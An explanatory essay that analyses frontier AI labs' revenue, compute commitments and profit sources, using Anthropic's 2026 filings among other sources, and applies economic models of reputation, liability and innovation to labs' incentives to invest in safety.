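# How the source of frontier AI labs' profits shapes their incentives to invest in safety

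## Where frontier labs' money comes from

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models available. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have little business apart from their models. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI belong to larger companies with other income (Alphabet, Meta and the rocket maker SpaceX, respectively). Frontier models cost billions of dollars to develop and carry risks. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

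How much a lab will give up to reduce such risks may depend on how it earns its money. If customers pay a lab well because its model is the best on the market, every month of extra testing gives a rival a month to catch up. A company that reaches people through a phone or a search engine can probably wait longer, though it also has a well-known brand to protect. These are inferences from incentives, and labs may behave differently. Testing them requires some idea of where each lab's profits come from, which the labs' accounts show only in part.

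### Some terms

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Labs usually charge for it by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Inference and training both use large amounts of computing power, or "compute", most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as these chips and data centres. A lab that rents its compute can have almost no capex and still owe enormous sums to the companies that supply it.

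Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. It excludes the cost of developing models. A frontier lab may spend more on developing its next model than on serving its current one, so it can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

Safety spending, as used here, means all that a lab gives up for safety. Some of it is ordinary expense:

- research into how to understand and control models;
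- testing, which looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour before and after release;
- safeguards, the filters and monitors that run alongside a model (their extra computing cost is the safeguard overhead);
- security against the theft of models and data.

A lab also gives up profit when it delays training or releasing a model for safety, which is the delay cost, and when it refuses to sell to someone it does not trust. Accountants would normally record research and testing as development costs, and safeguards as part of the cost of serving customers. Delay and refused sales are not recorded as expenses. They only lower revenue, so an outsider cannot tell from its accounts whether a lab is cautious or has a weak product.

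### Four sources of profit and a test for each

A profit source is an advantage that produces part of a lab's profit margin. We can identify one by asking what part of its margin the lab would lose without that advantage.

A lab's quality premium is the extra margin it earns because its model is better than its rivals'. If rivals matched the model tomorrow, the lab would have to cut its prices or lose customers, and the margin it lost would be that premium.

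Distribution is control of the products, defaults and accounts through which people reach a model. If every user had to choose a product again today, with no default setting, saved history or bundle with office software, some would go elsewhere. The profit the lab would lose on those users is its profit from distribution.

A lab can also profit from inference itself, either because it serves tokens more cheaply than others, for example by using its own chips, or because computing power is scarce and owners of spare capacity can charge far more than it cost them. The gains from lower costs and from scarcity often go to different companies, as the accounts below show.

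Gated access means selling a model only to customers the lab has vetted and approved. If the lab opened the model to everyone, it would lose any premium those customers pay for exclusivity.

The four answers need not add up to a lab's whole margin, because each test measures how much margin the lab would lose without one advantage, with the others left in place. Suppose a customer brings in $100 of margin and stays only because the model is the best and also comes with software the customer already uses. Removing either advantage loses the $100, so the tests attribute $100 to quality and another $100 to distribution, which is double the real margin. If either advantage alone would keep the customer, removing just one loses nothing, so both tests give zero. Real customers are a mix of the two, which is one reason any percentage split of a lab's profits is a judgement.

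### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains the most detailed public financial accounts of an independent frontier lab. A company files this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results a week later.

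Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first six months of 2026 it took in $16.28 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about $13.1 billion of that, or 80%, came from business customers who pay for what they use. The cost of revenue for the tokens Anthropic served was $2.4 billion, up 135% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 1,300%.

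If $2.4 billion was the whole cost of revenue, the gross margin was about 85%. The same arithmetic gives roughly 12% for the first half of 2025. Such a large rise is plausible because Anthropic had committed to much of its capacity in advance and then found far more paying work for it. Still, outsiders had expected a much lower margin. Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, used data on compute to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That is close to the 45% of first-half revenue left after subtracting all compute, including training, so the 85% and 44% figures may differ mainly in which costs they include.

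Kahn also gave a figure of $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research and development, but this is most likely the entire research and development expense, including staff. It cannot be compute alone, because Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, took a total of $8.95 billion for all compute and infrastructure from the same filing. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, put compute at 55% of first-half revenue, which comes to the same amount. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from $8.95 billion leaves about $6.55 billion of compute, and adding the $3.15 billion Franzen listed for personnel gives $9.7 billion. The exact match is probably partly a coincidence, since some of the staff must work in sales or administration, but the size is right.

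This also clarifies Anthropic's claim to earn more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on compute. The ratio would be only 1.35 on Kahn's figures, and it is 1.8 on the corrected first-half total. The claim is true of the second quarter alone, when Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute.

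### The third quarter

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the three months to the end of September, even as revenue reached $16,956 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blamed $5.0 billion of spending on compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Compute for the quarter came to nearly $10 billion, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

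| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Compute ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 0.50 | −2.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | just under 10 | about 1.7 | −0.6 |

The first-quarter row is the first half minus the second quarter. All the 2026 figures come from unaudited interim accounts.

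The loss is weak evidence about whether the business can make money. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, and a 12% lower price on the short-term compute would alone have removed the loss. It matters more here that Anthropic was charging less for some of its tokens while paying more for some of its compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Growth slowed from 144% to 47% a quarter, and the adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%. In a shortage, the gains go to companies with spare capacity, and Anthropic was buying capacity that quarter.

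The net losses look far worse, at $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Franzen traced $72.4 billion of the first-half loss to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. These are loans that turn into shares, and the charge grows as the company becomes more valuable. The charge doesn't reduce the cash Anthropic can spend on safety, and its cash position is strong. Operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it.

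### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Tully found that Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half was only $482 million. The company rents, so its contracts show its long-term bet on AI better than its capital expenditure does. According to Rijo's report on the amended filing, its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

Other totals circulated in the days before. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully $630 billion across seven contracts, and Kahn up to $750 billion. They added up different sets of agreements at different dates, and the terms of those agreements vary. According to Zinner's review of the main ones, Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033 and $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036, however little of the capacity it uses. The minimum for Google through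 July 2033 has risen from $114.5 billion in the first filing to $121.3 billion. The SpaceX deals total $120.5 billion, but after the first months of 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A five-year equipment lease adds $125.2 billion in rent, for data centres that partners will build and run for Anthropic's own use. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion that Tully counted.

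*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of Anthropic's total obligations falls due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly from October 2026, that is about $105 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. The company can meet its obligations only if sales keep growing or investors keep funding it.

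Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Kahn put the company's contracted but not yet earned revenue at about $10.8 billion. Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron reported its audited figures for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, again increased by changes in the value of financial instruments.

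Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which is both OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. Microsoft also received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. Together, Microsoft and another investor, the Japanese group SoftBank, supplied about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

Only partial figures are available for 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue stretched over a full year) passed $40 billion in August, three times its level a year before. It also cites a reported run rate of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, which is more than a full year of sales at August's pace would cover. OpenAI seems to have been earning less than a dollar per dollar of compute while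 Anthropic earned well over one, although comparing a run rate with a spending plan is imprecise.

OpenAI's long-term compute commitments are similar in scale to Anthropic's. In a September newsletter post in *AI*, Parekh (2026) put them at $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic, though Anthropic's later filings have overtaken its figure.

### Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX

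The large technology companies build most of the data centres that the labs rent. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US economic output. The biggest cloud companies had been raising their capital spending by around 70% a year, and this spending was absorbing most of their operating profits.

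These companies' earnings from AI are harder to establish, because they report results by line of business and do not give a separate profit for their frontier models. The labs' contracts give a partial view. Microsoft received somewhat under $17 billion from OpenAI in 2025, according to the accounts above. Anthropic's minimum payments average roughly $17 billion a year to Google and about $11 billion to Amazon. Amazon has also gained from its shares in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report that the company raised the valuation of its stakes in private companies by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of Anthropic.

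Google competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, but it also sells Anthropic compute, owns its shares and buys its products. In March, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more under certain conditions, according to Zinner. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a sale but gets part of the money back through Anthropic's compute payments and its shares in the company.

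Epoch AI estimated that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Half of Google's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which includes business use of Gemini as well as outside customers. The other half went to DeepMind and to uses such as recommendation systems. Meta owned around 10% of the world total. In mid-2025, about half of Meta's compute ran the systems that choose advertisements and posts, though the company has since focused more on frontier models. Better models may benefit Meta by increasing the time people spend on Instagram, which would not show up in any account of AI revenue.

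SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the clearest case of a lab's parent earning money from scarce compute. In its prospectus, SpaceX disclosed an agreement to rent data-centre capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The deals had grown by October 2026, when Zinner reported that payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. That is about $37 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic is bound to pay Google. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reported the same month that SpaceX had made its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business. Rent from a rival lab probably explains a good part of that profit, although Anthropic could end the arrangement in 2027.

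### Where the accounts mislead

The first difficulty in measuring a lab's gross margin is how to account for free users, who use compute without paying. A lab can count that compute as a cost of serving customers or as a marketing expense, on the theory that some free users will later subscribe. Counting it as marketing makes the gross margin look better without changing how much money the lab has. The choice matters most for labs with a very large number of free users. It also affects safety figures, because safeguards have to cover free conversations too, and their overhead would be classified the same way as the compute.

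Revenue that labs share with cloud companies causes a similar problem. Many businesses buy models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and the cloud company keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and the tokens cost $30 to serve. A lab that records the sale gross reports $100 of revenue and may book the $20 as a selling cost, which gives a gross margin of 70%. A lab that records it net reports $80 of revenue and a gross margin of 62.5%. The run rates of two labs that choose differently are not comparable without adjustment. Cape Fear Advisors listed the choice between gross and net among the main questions that Anthropic's filing would have to settle.

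Franzen reported $3.17 billion of first-half costs at Anthropic under "sales, marketing and partnerships". The word "partnerships" suggests that this includes payments to cloud partners. If the $3.17 billion were all counted as cost of revenue, Anthropic's gross margin would drop from 85% to about 66%. Some of it is surely ordinary selling expense, so the fairest figure is somewhere in between.

Because of the same partnerships, some of the compute that runs a lab's models is not counted as the lab's. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI shares in the revenue, but the machines do not count towards OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI thought that including them might raise the total by around 25%. OpenAI has no operational control over those machines, so safeguards that it doesn't pay for may also protect its models in use.

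By far the largest cost that gross margin leaves out is the development of new models. Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.3 billion left about $13.9 billion after the cost of serving tokens, but after research, staff, sales and all other expenses it had an operating loss of $693 million. The 85% margin still gives an idea of what Anthropic could earn for a while if it stopped developing new models, though few people in the industry think it could stop for long. If customers move to whichever model is best, then research spending is in effect a running cost of keeping them, and the gross margin overstates how profitable the business is.

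None of these figures list safety spending separately. The shares of computing power that labs say they devote to safety come from other documents and are discussed later.

### Which lab depends on which source

The table gives a rough placing. It omits gated access because the published figures do not separate revenue from restricted models.

| Company | Model quality | Distribution | Inference |
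|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Large | Small | Small |
| OpenAI | Some | Large | Small |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Some | Large | Large |
| Meta | Small | Large | Small |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Small | Some | Large |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Small | Some | Large |

Anthropic comes closest to relying on the quality of its model alone for its income. Most of its revenue comes from usage that customers can move elsewhere at short notice, and it has no phone, search engine or office suite to hold them. Its slower growth in the third quarter supports this reading. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals' and OpenAI had improved, although he also mentioned customers' objections to data-retention rules and a possible summer lull. However, Rijo reported that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much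 by September 2026, and firms that have built Claude that deeply into their work might not leave as soon as a rival caught up. As more of them sign multi-year contracts, part of the premium Anthropic now earns from quality will come from distribution instead.

Anthropic's score for inference could be too low. Forlini reported that the company told investors it had spent years on software that saves money by moving work between different kinds of chips, and its serving costs grew far more slowly than its sales. But rivals with their own chips also save money, and Anthropic's purchases of short-term compute in the third quarter were expensive.

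OpenAI's revenue leans towards consumers. InterCapital, an investment firm, attributed about 85% of Anthropic's revenue to business customers and called OpenAI's mix the inverse. This description is loose, and InterCapital has an interest in the sector, but it fits what is generally known about ChatGPT. A consumer who has used one assistant for two years and has old conversations stored there has a reason to stay even if another model did better on last month's tests. OpenAI also sells coding tools and developer access, where quality matters more.

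Alphabet is strong in every category. It can place Gemini in products that people already use, it designs its own chips, and it rents capacity to others. Its profits probably depend less than Anthropic's on having the best model in a given month. Meta also has products that people already use, but it has no cloud business. Microsoft and Amazon are in the table mainly because they earn money from running other companies' models, which Microsoft can also add to software that offices already have. Their own frontier models contribute little to these earnings. xAI can reach people through the social network X, but on present evidence SpaceX earns more from renting out its data centres than from Grok, xAI's model.

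Labs that publish their model weights, such as China's DeepSeek, fit the scheme less well because anyone with enough chips can download and serve their models. The developer therefore cannot charge much extra for quality and has to earn money from cheap inference or something else. These labs still affect other labs' profits. Epoch AI judged such models not too far behind in quality, and a customer who can get nearly the same answers for less has a reason to ask for a discount.

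Other analysts could reasonably rank several of these entries higher or lower. The ranking will also go out of date quickly. Anthropic had little revenue in 2024, and xAI's parent became a major landlord to its competitor within a few months.

### Profits that have not arrived yet

Several of these businesses lose money or make very little, so a lab's incentive to spend on safety often depends on the profits it expects to earn in the future. Economists call the present value of those expected profits the franchise value, and a serious accident could destroy it.

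Nearly all of Anthropic's value is of this kind. Tully reported an expected stock-market value of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is about $10 billion, so investors would be paying some 180 times current earnings, even with earnings generously defined. PitchBook calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%. That revenue would be five to seven times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter.

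A lab that expects large future profits has a great deal to lose from a disaster. It has just as much reason to fear falling behind, since it might then never earn those profits. Anthropic has some legal room to weigh safety against profit because it is a public benefit corporation. Its charter requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Even so, Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic's managers expected at least some investors to pay less for the shares because of such costs.

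Compute commitments make it harder for a lab to hold back a model. A lab with few fixed costs could wait, but Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft well into the 2030s, whether or not the model is on sale.

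## What makes a profit-seeking company pay for safety

A company that cared only about profit would still pay for some safety, because accidents drive away customers and lead to lawsuits and trouble with regulators. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) was an early attempt to apply this reasoning to AI. It argues that markets, liability law and regulation push companies in most industries towards safe products, but that these pressures are weaker for AI companies.

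Their argument was in words. A small formula makes it easier to see which features of a business should matter, and by how much.

### A spending rule

Suppose a lab spends s billion dollars a year on safety. If it spent nothing, its yearly chance of a serious accident would be h₀. Spending lowers that chance to h₀·e^(−ks), where k measures how effective the spending is. With k = 0.5, each extra billion removes about 39% of the remaining risk, so the first billion lowers the risk the most and no amount brings it to zero.

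An accident destroys a share λ of the company's franchise value V. The yearly cost of safety and accidents together is then

s + h₀·e^(−ks)·λV

The lab keeps this as low as possible by spending until the last dollar reduces expected accident losses by exactly one dollar, which happens when k·h₀·e^(−ks)·λV = 1. Solving for s gives

s* = (1/k) · ln(k·h₀·λV)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the answer is negative, the lab spends nothing.

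The table applies the rule with invented numbers, h₀ = 5% and k = 0.5. Only the comparisons between rows mean anything.

| Whose losses count | Franchise value ($bn) | Share lost | Loss in an accident ($bn) | Best yearly spending ($bn) | Yearly risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.8 | 2% |
| Company | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 4.0 | 0.7% |
| Company | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 6.0 | 0.25% |
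| Company | 4,000 | 0.1 | 400 | 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Society as a whole | – | – | 5,000 | 9.7 | 0.04% |

In the formula, a company's spending on safety depends on λV, the money its owners would lose in an accident, where V is the company's value and λ is the share of that value lost. A company worth $4 trillion that would lose a tenth of its value therefore spends more than one worth $1 trillion that would lose three tenths, but less than one worth $1 trillion that would lose eight tenths. The source of profit matters here only if it changes λV. A lab whose customers can leave at short notice probably has a high λ. A large parent company with a search engine or an advertising business probably has a lower λ and a much higher V, and it is not obvious which of the two has more to lose.

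Risk also varies much more than spending. Each doubling of λV adds about $1.4 billion to the best spending level and halves the remaining risk. In the table, society's ideal spending is about five times that of the least exposed company, but the risk society would accept is one-fiftieth as large. A company with less than $40 billion to lose would spend nothing, even if its accidents could do as much harm as any other company's.

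Nobody knows k for AI, and a higher k does not always lead a company to spend more. If k rose from 0.5 to 1, the company with $100 billion at stake would cut its spending from $1.8 billion to $1.6 billion, and its yearly risk would still fall from 2% to 1%. So a lab that spends less than its rivals may be careless or may have better methods.

### Delay, safeguards and sales

The simple rule treats a dollar of safety as costing exactly a dollar. Let s now stand only for what the lab pays out directly on research, testing and security. Suppose each of those dollars also brings d dollars of delay cost and f dollars of safeguard overhead, and wins b dollars of extra profit from customers who prefer a safer product. The net cost of a dollar of direct spending is then c = 1 + d + f − b, and the rule becomes

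s* = (1/k) · ln(k·h₀·λV / c)

For the company with $100 billion at stake, if delay and safeguards double the net cost, so that c = 2, the best direct spending falls from $1.8 billion to about $0.4 billion. If safer products increase sales enough to lower c to 0.5, that spending rises to $3.2 billion. In reality d, f and b would change as spending grew, but the direction of each effect would be the same.

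The profit source probably affects these terms at least as much as it affects λV. Delay costs a lab the most in a close race for the best model, and safeguard overhead costs the most when computing power is scarce, because the lab could have sold the tokens that its filters use.

The sales term can be negative. A filter that refuses harmless requests drives customers away, and a better filter that refuses fewer of them wins customers back. Customers notice this kind of safety work within days, but they can't see whether a lab has tested its model for a failure that might occur once in ten million conversations. A company guided by b will therefore favour the safety work that its customers notice.

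### Profit margins as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied why a company would supply quality that buyers cannot see before they buy. They considered companies whose managers "place no value on honesty per se" and whose promises no court will enforce. Such a company can always make a quick gain by selling a poor product at the price of a good one, but Klein and Leffler assumed that every buyer would then find out and never return.

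Even that threat does not work in a perfectly competitive market. Competition drives the price down to the cost of production, so the company earns nothing extra from future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. Honesty pays only if the price stays far enough above cost that the profit from one period of cheating is less than (1 + r)/r times the profit from one period of honest trade, where r is the interest rate per period. At an interest rate of 5%, a company stays honest unless cheating earns at least 21 times as much as honest trade. At 25%, the threshold is only 5 times.

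The margin works like a bond that the company forfeits if it cheats. Klein and Leffler found the idea in Adam Smith, who noted that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because people trusted them with precious metals. They added that investments a company cannot resell, such as advertising for its brand, also act as a bond, because the company loses their value if its customers leave.

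A frontier lab's bond is mostly the future profits it would lose if it were caught breaking its promises. A lab that expects rivals to overtake it within a year should discount those profits heavily, so its promises about testing that customers can't see are less credible. A company that sells tokens at barely more than cost has little future profit to lose, so its customers would need some other reason to trust it.

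Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the margin must be. If c(q) is the cost of quality q, and c(q₀) the cost of the lowest quality anyone can sell, the price must be

p(q) = c(q) + r·(c(q) − c(q₀))

Suppose a good product costs $100 to make, the worst permitted product costs $60, and r is 10%. The good product must then sell for $104. The extra $4 is just enough to keep the company from cutting quality and losing its reputation.

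That calculation assumes that buyers discover the true quality after one period. Shapiro also considered features that buyers may fail to detect even after using a product, and gave safety features as his example. If buyers miss the true quality with probability γ in each period, r/(1 − γ) replaces r in the formula. With γ at 90%, the necessary premium rises from $4 to $40. If customers refuse to pay that much, the market settles on worse products. A higher legal minimum quality lowers the premium because cheating saves less. If the worst permitted product cost $80 to make, the premium would fall by half. However, buyers who were content with the cheapest product would have to pay more or go without.

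Shapiro's premium compensates a company for the losses it takes early on, when it has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers trust it. An established lab's high margins may partly be a return on such losses, and a law that reduced those margins would weaken the lab's incentive to stay careful.

### The customers closest to leaving

Even if buyers could judge safety perfectly, a company with some power over its prices might supply the wrong amount of it. Spence traced this problem in 1975 to information missing from prices. A company can learn from its sales what the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy, wants, but it can't learn from prices how much its more committed customers value quality.

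Suppose a safeguard costs $10 per customer. Most customers would pay $30 for it, but those closest to leaving would pay only $2. A company that charges everyone the same price and wants to keep them all can raise that price by only $2, so it leaves the safeguard out, even though the average customer values it at almost $20 more than it costs.

The result reverses when the marginal customer is the cautious one. A lab trying to win its first hospitals and banks may build safeguards that its existing customers, mostly programmers, would never have paid for. For a consumer chatbot, the marginal customer may be someone who uses it twice a month and dislikes being refused. Two labs with equal market power could therefore choose quite different levels of safety because their marginal customers differ. A lab can avoid the problem by selling several versions at different prices, as long as safety-minded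 customers are willing to identify themselves.

Spence wrote about monopolies. No frontier lab is a monopoly, though each has some freedom to set its own prices. He also pointed out that a regulator would need to know how much the average customer values quality but can't infer this from the market price.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

Courts can make a company pay for harm to its customers and to strangers. This liability adds to what the company loses in an accident, but owners with limited liability can't lose more than the company is worth. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied what happens when the harm exceeds the injurer's assets. In his model, the injurer balances the cost of care against the expected penalty, so someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. Shavell imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets building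 a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, most of which would fall on other people.

Suppose an AI accident would do $5 trillion of harm and courts would order full compensation. A lab worth $1 trillion could lose no more than its own value, so it would spend $6.4 billion a year on safety, well short of the $9.7 billion that would be best for society. The remaining risk of an accident would be 0.2% a year, five times the level that would be best for society. A company worth $4 trillion would spend $9.2 billion. A lab inside a very large company therefore has a stronger incentive to invest in safety than an independent lab that could do equal harm, unless the parent can confine the liability to a subsidiary with few assets.

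A company's incentive to pay for safety also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose due care costs $9.7 billion a year and the company faces no losses other than liability. A lab worth $1,000 billion does better by spending $6.4 billion and running a 0.2% yearly risk of ruin, which costs it $2.0 billion a year on average. The total, $8.4 billion, is less than the cost of due care. But a company worth more than about $1,840 billion does better to take due care and avoid liability, even though a company at that threshold could pay for barely a third of the harm.

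Negligence law works this well only if judges know what counts as due care. They have a reasonable idea of this for car brakes, but even specialists disagree about which tests are adequate for frontier models.

Insurance is only a limited remedy. Shavell calculated that if a person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Companies that cannot pay in full therefore have little reason to insure. Insurance also makes clients less careful when the insurer can't check their precautions, because the insurer takes over their losses. An insurer that can check may restore the incentive for care by charging careless clients more. Askell and colleagues added that some harms from AI could be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

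Shavell's result has exceptions. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) showed that some risk-averse injurers who can't pay full damages take more care than those who can. This may apply to founders with all their wealth in one lab, but it applies less to diversified shareholders.

### Replacing one's own product

A company that already earns good money from its current product loses less by delaying a new one. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared what an outside inventor and a monopolist would gain from an invention that cuts production costs. An outside inventor who licenses a major invention to a competitive industry can collect the full monopoly profit, P′. A monopolist that already earns P gains only P′ − P, since the new profit replaces the old. For smaller inventions, the monopolist still gains less than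 the inventor, because it sells less than a competitive industry would and so saves less in total. Arrow called the monopolist's existing market power "a strong disincentive to further innovation".

Suppose an established lab earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $12 billion a year from the next one. Holding the new model back for a year of testing costs the lab $2 billion. A newcomer with no current product would lose the whole $12 billion from the same delay. On this argument, an incumbent can be more patient about releasing a new model.

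Competition can easily undo this patience. If a rival will launch a similar model anyway and cut the incumbent's profit to $3 billion, the year of testing costs the incumbent $9 billion. Arrow excluded such cases from his result. By monopoly he meant a market with barriers that keep newcomers out, and he considered a temporary lead from an earlier invention closer to competition. A lab that earns its margin by having the best model has only a temporary lead. Control of defaults and accounts is nearer to a barrier. If replacement makes any lab patient, it should therefore be one with strong distribution.

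This kind of patience can also slow progress on safety. A company whose customers will stay regardless gains little by innovating, including by making its product safer, so it may be slow both to release new models and to improve its safeguards.

### Harms that nobody can trace

All these incentives depend on people being able to tell who caused an accident. If they can tell only some of the time, the company multiplies λV by the probability of being found out. With $100 billion at stake, a 50% chance of detection reduces the company's best level of safety spending from $1.8 billion to about $0.4 billion, and a chance below 40% reduces it to zero.

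Harm involving AI can be hard to trace to a single company for many reasons. A criminal may use several companies' models to plan an attack, and investigators may never learn which one supplied the crucial step. Askell and colleagues gave the example of declining trust in online sources, a harm so diffuse that a court could not easily hold any one company liable for it.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguished injurers whom nobody can find from injurers who cannot pay, two cases that earlier writers had often treated as the same. The two problems call for different remedies. If courts hold injurers liable for only one harm in four, they can in principle restore the incentive to take care by multiplying damages by four. But this works only while the company has money left to pay, so it has no effect on a lab that could already lose everything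 under ordinary damages.

Sometimes the public knows that an AI model caused harm but doesn't know or care which lab made it. Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers can't identify the maker of a bad product, every company in the industry loses sales. The lab at fault then bears only its share of the losses, and careful labs lose sales over a failure they could not have prevented.

### Accidents that end the market

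An accident could also close the whole market, if governments banned frontier models or if the harm were so great that little commerce remained. The rule works badly for such events because λ cannot exceed 1, so once the company has lost everything, further harm doesn't change the calculation. A scandal that bankrupts the lab and a disaster that kills millions of people are the same financial loss to its owners. A company following the rule would therefore spend its money on preventing whichever event was more likely or could be prevented more cheaply, which would usually be the scandal.

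Careless rivals further weaken a lab's incentive to pay for safety. A lab that expects $100 billion of profit a year for as long as it survives has a franchise value of $1 trillion at a 10% discount rate. A 10% chance each year that somebody else's accident will end the market halves that value to $500 billion. If the lab's own accident would also cost it everything, its best safety spending falls from $6.4 billion to $5.1 billion, because it has less expected future profit to protect. On purely financial grounds, investors who believe that disaster is likely whatever their own company does should want it to spend less on prevention.

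Askell and colleagues worried about a related case, a sudden leap in AI progress. The leading company might then gain so much power over its competitors that it hardly had to care how customers reacted, and courts might respond too slowly. The researchers concluded that checks before deployment would be more useful than penalties afterwards.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

Arrow also explained that companies underinvest in research because knowledge is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. An inventor who sells it to one buyer creates a competitor, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents protect only part of it. The shortfall is worst in basic research, which is mainly useful for other people's further research. Much safety research is like this. A method for reading a model's internal workings may take years to develop, but rivals can begin using it within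 weeks of publication.

Unlike most research, safety research can benefit a lab when its rivals use it. Imagine five labs, each worth $1,000 billion, in an industry where an accident at one lab costs every lab a tenth of its value. If each lab considers only its own losses, it spends $1.8 billion on safety and has a 2% yearly risk of an accident. If it also counted the losses its accidents cause the other labs, it would spend $5.1 billion. At the lower level of spending, each lab loses an average of $8 billion a year through accidents at its four rivals. A safety method that cut the rivals' risk by a tenth would therefore be worth $0.8 billion a year to the lab that gave it away.

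So labs have some reason to publish safety research but too little reason to produce it. The reason to publish disappears if the research also improves the product. Better control over what a model refuses attracts customers, and a lab that published the technique would lose that advantage. We would therefore expect labs to underfund research on rare and catastrophic failures but publish it freely, and to invest more heavily and more secretly in making models reliable for paying customers.

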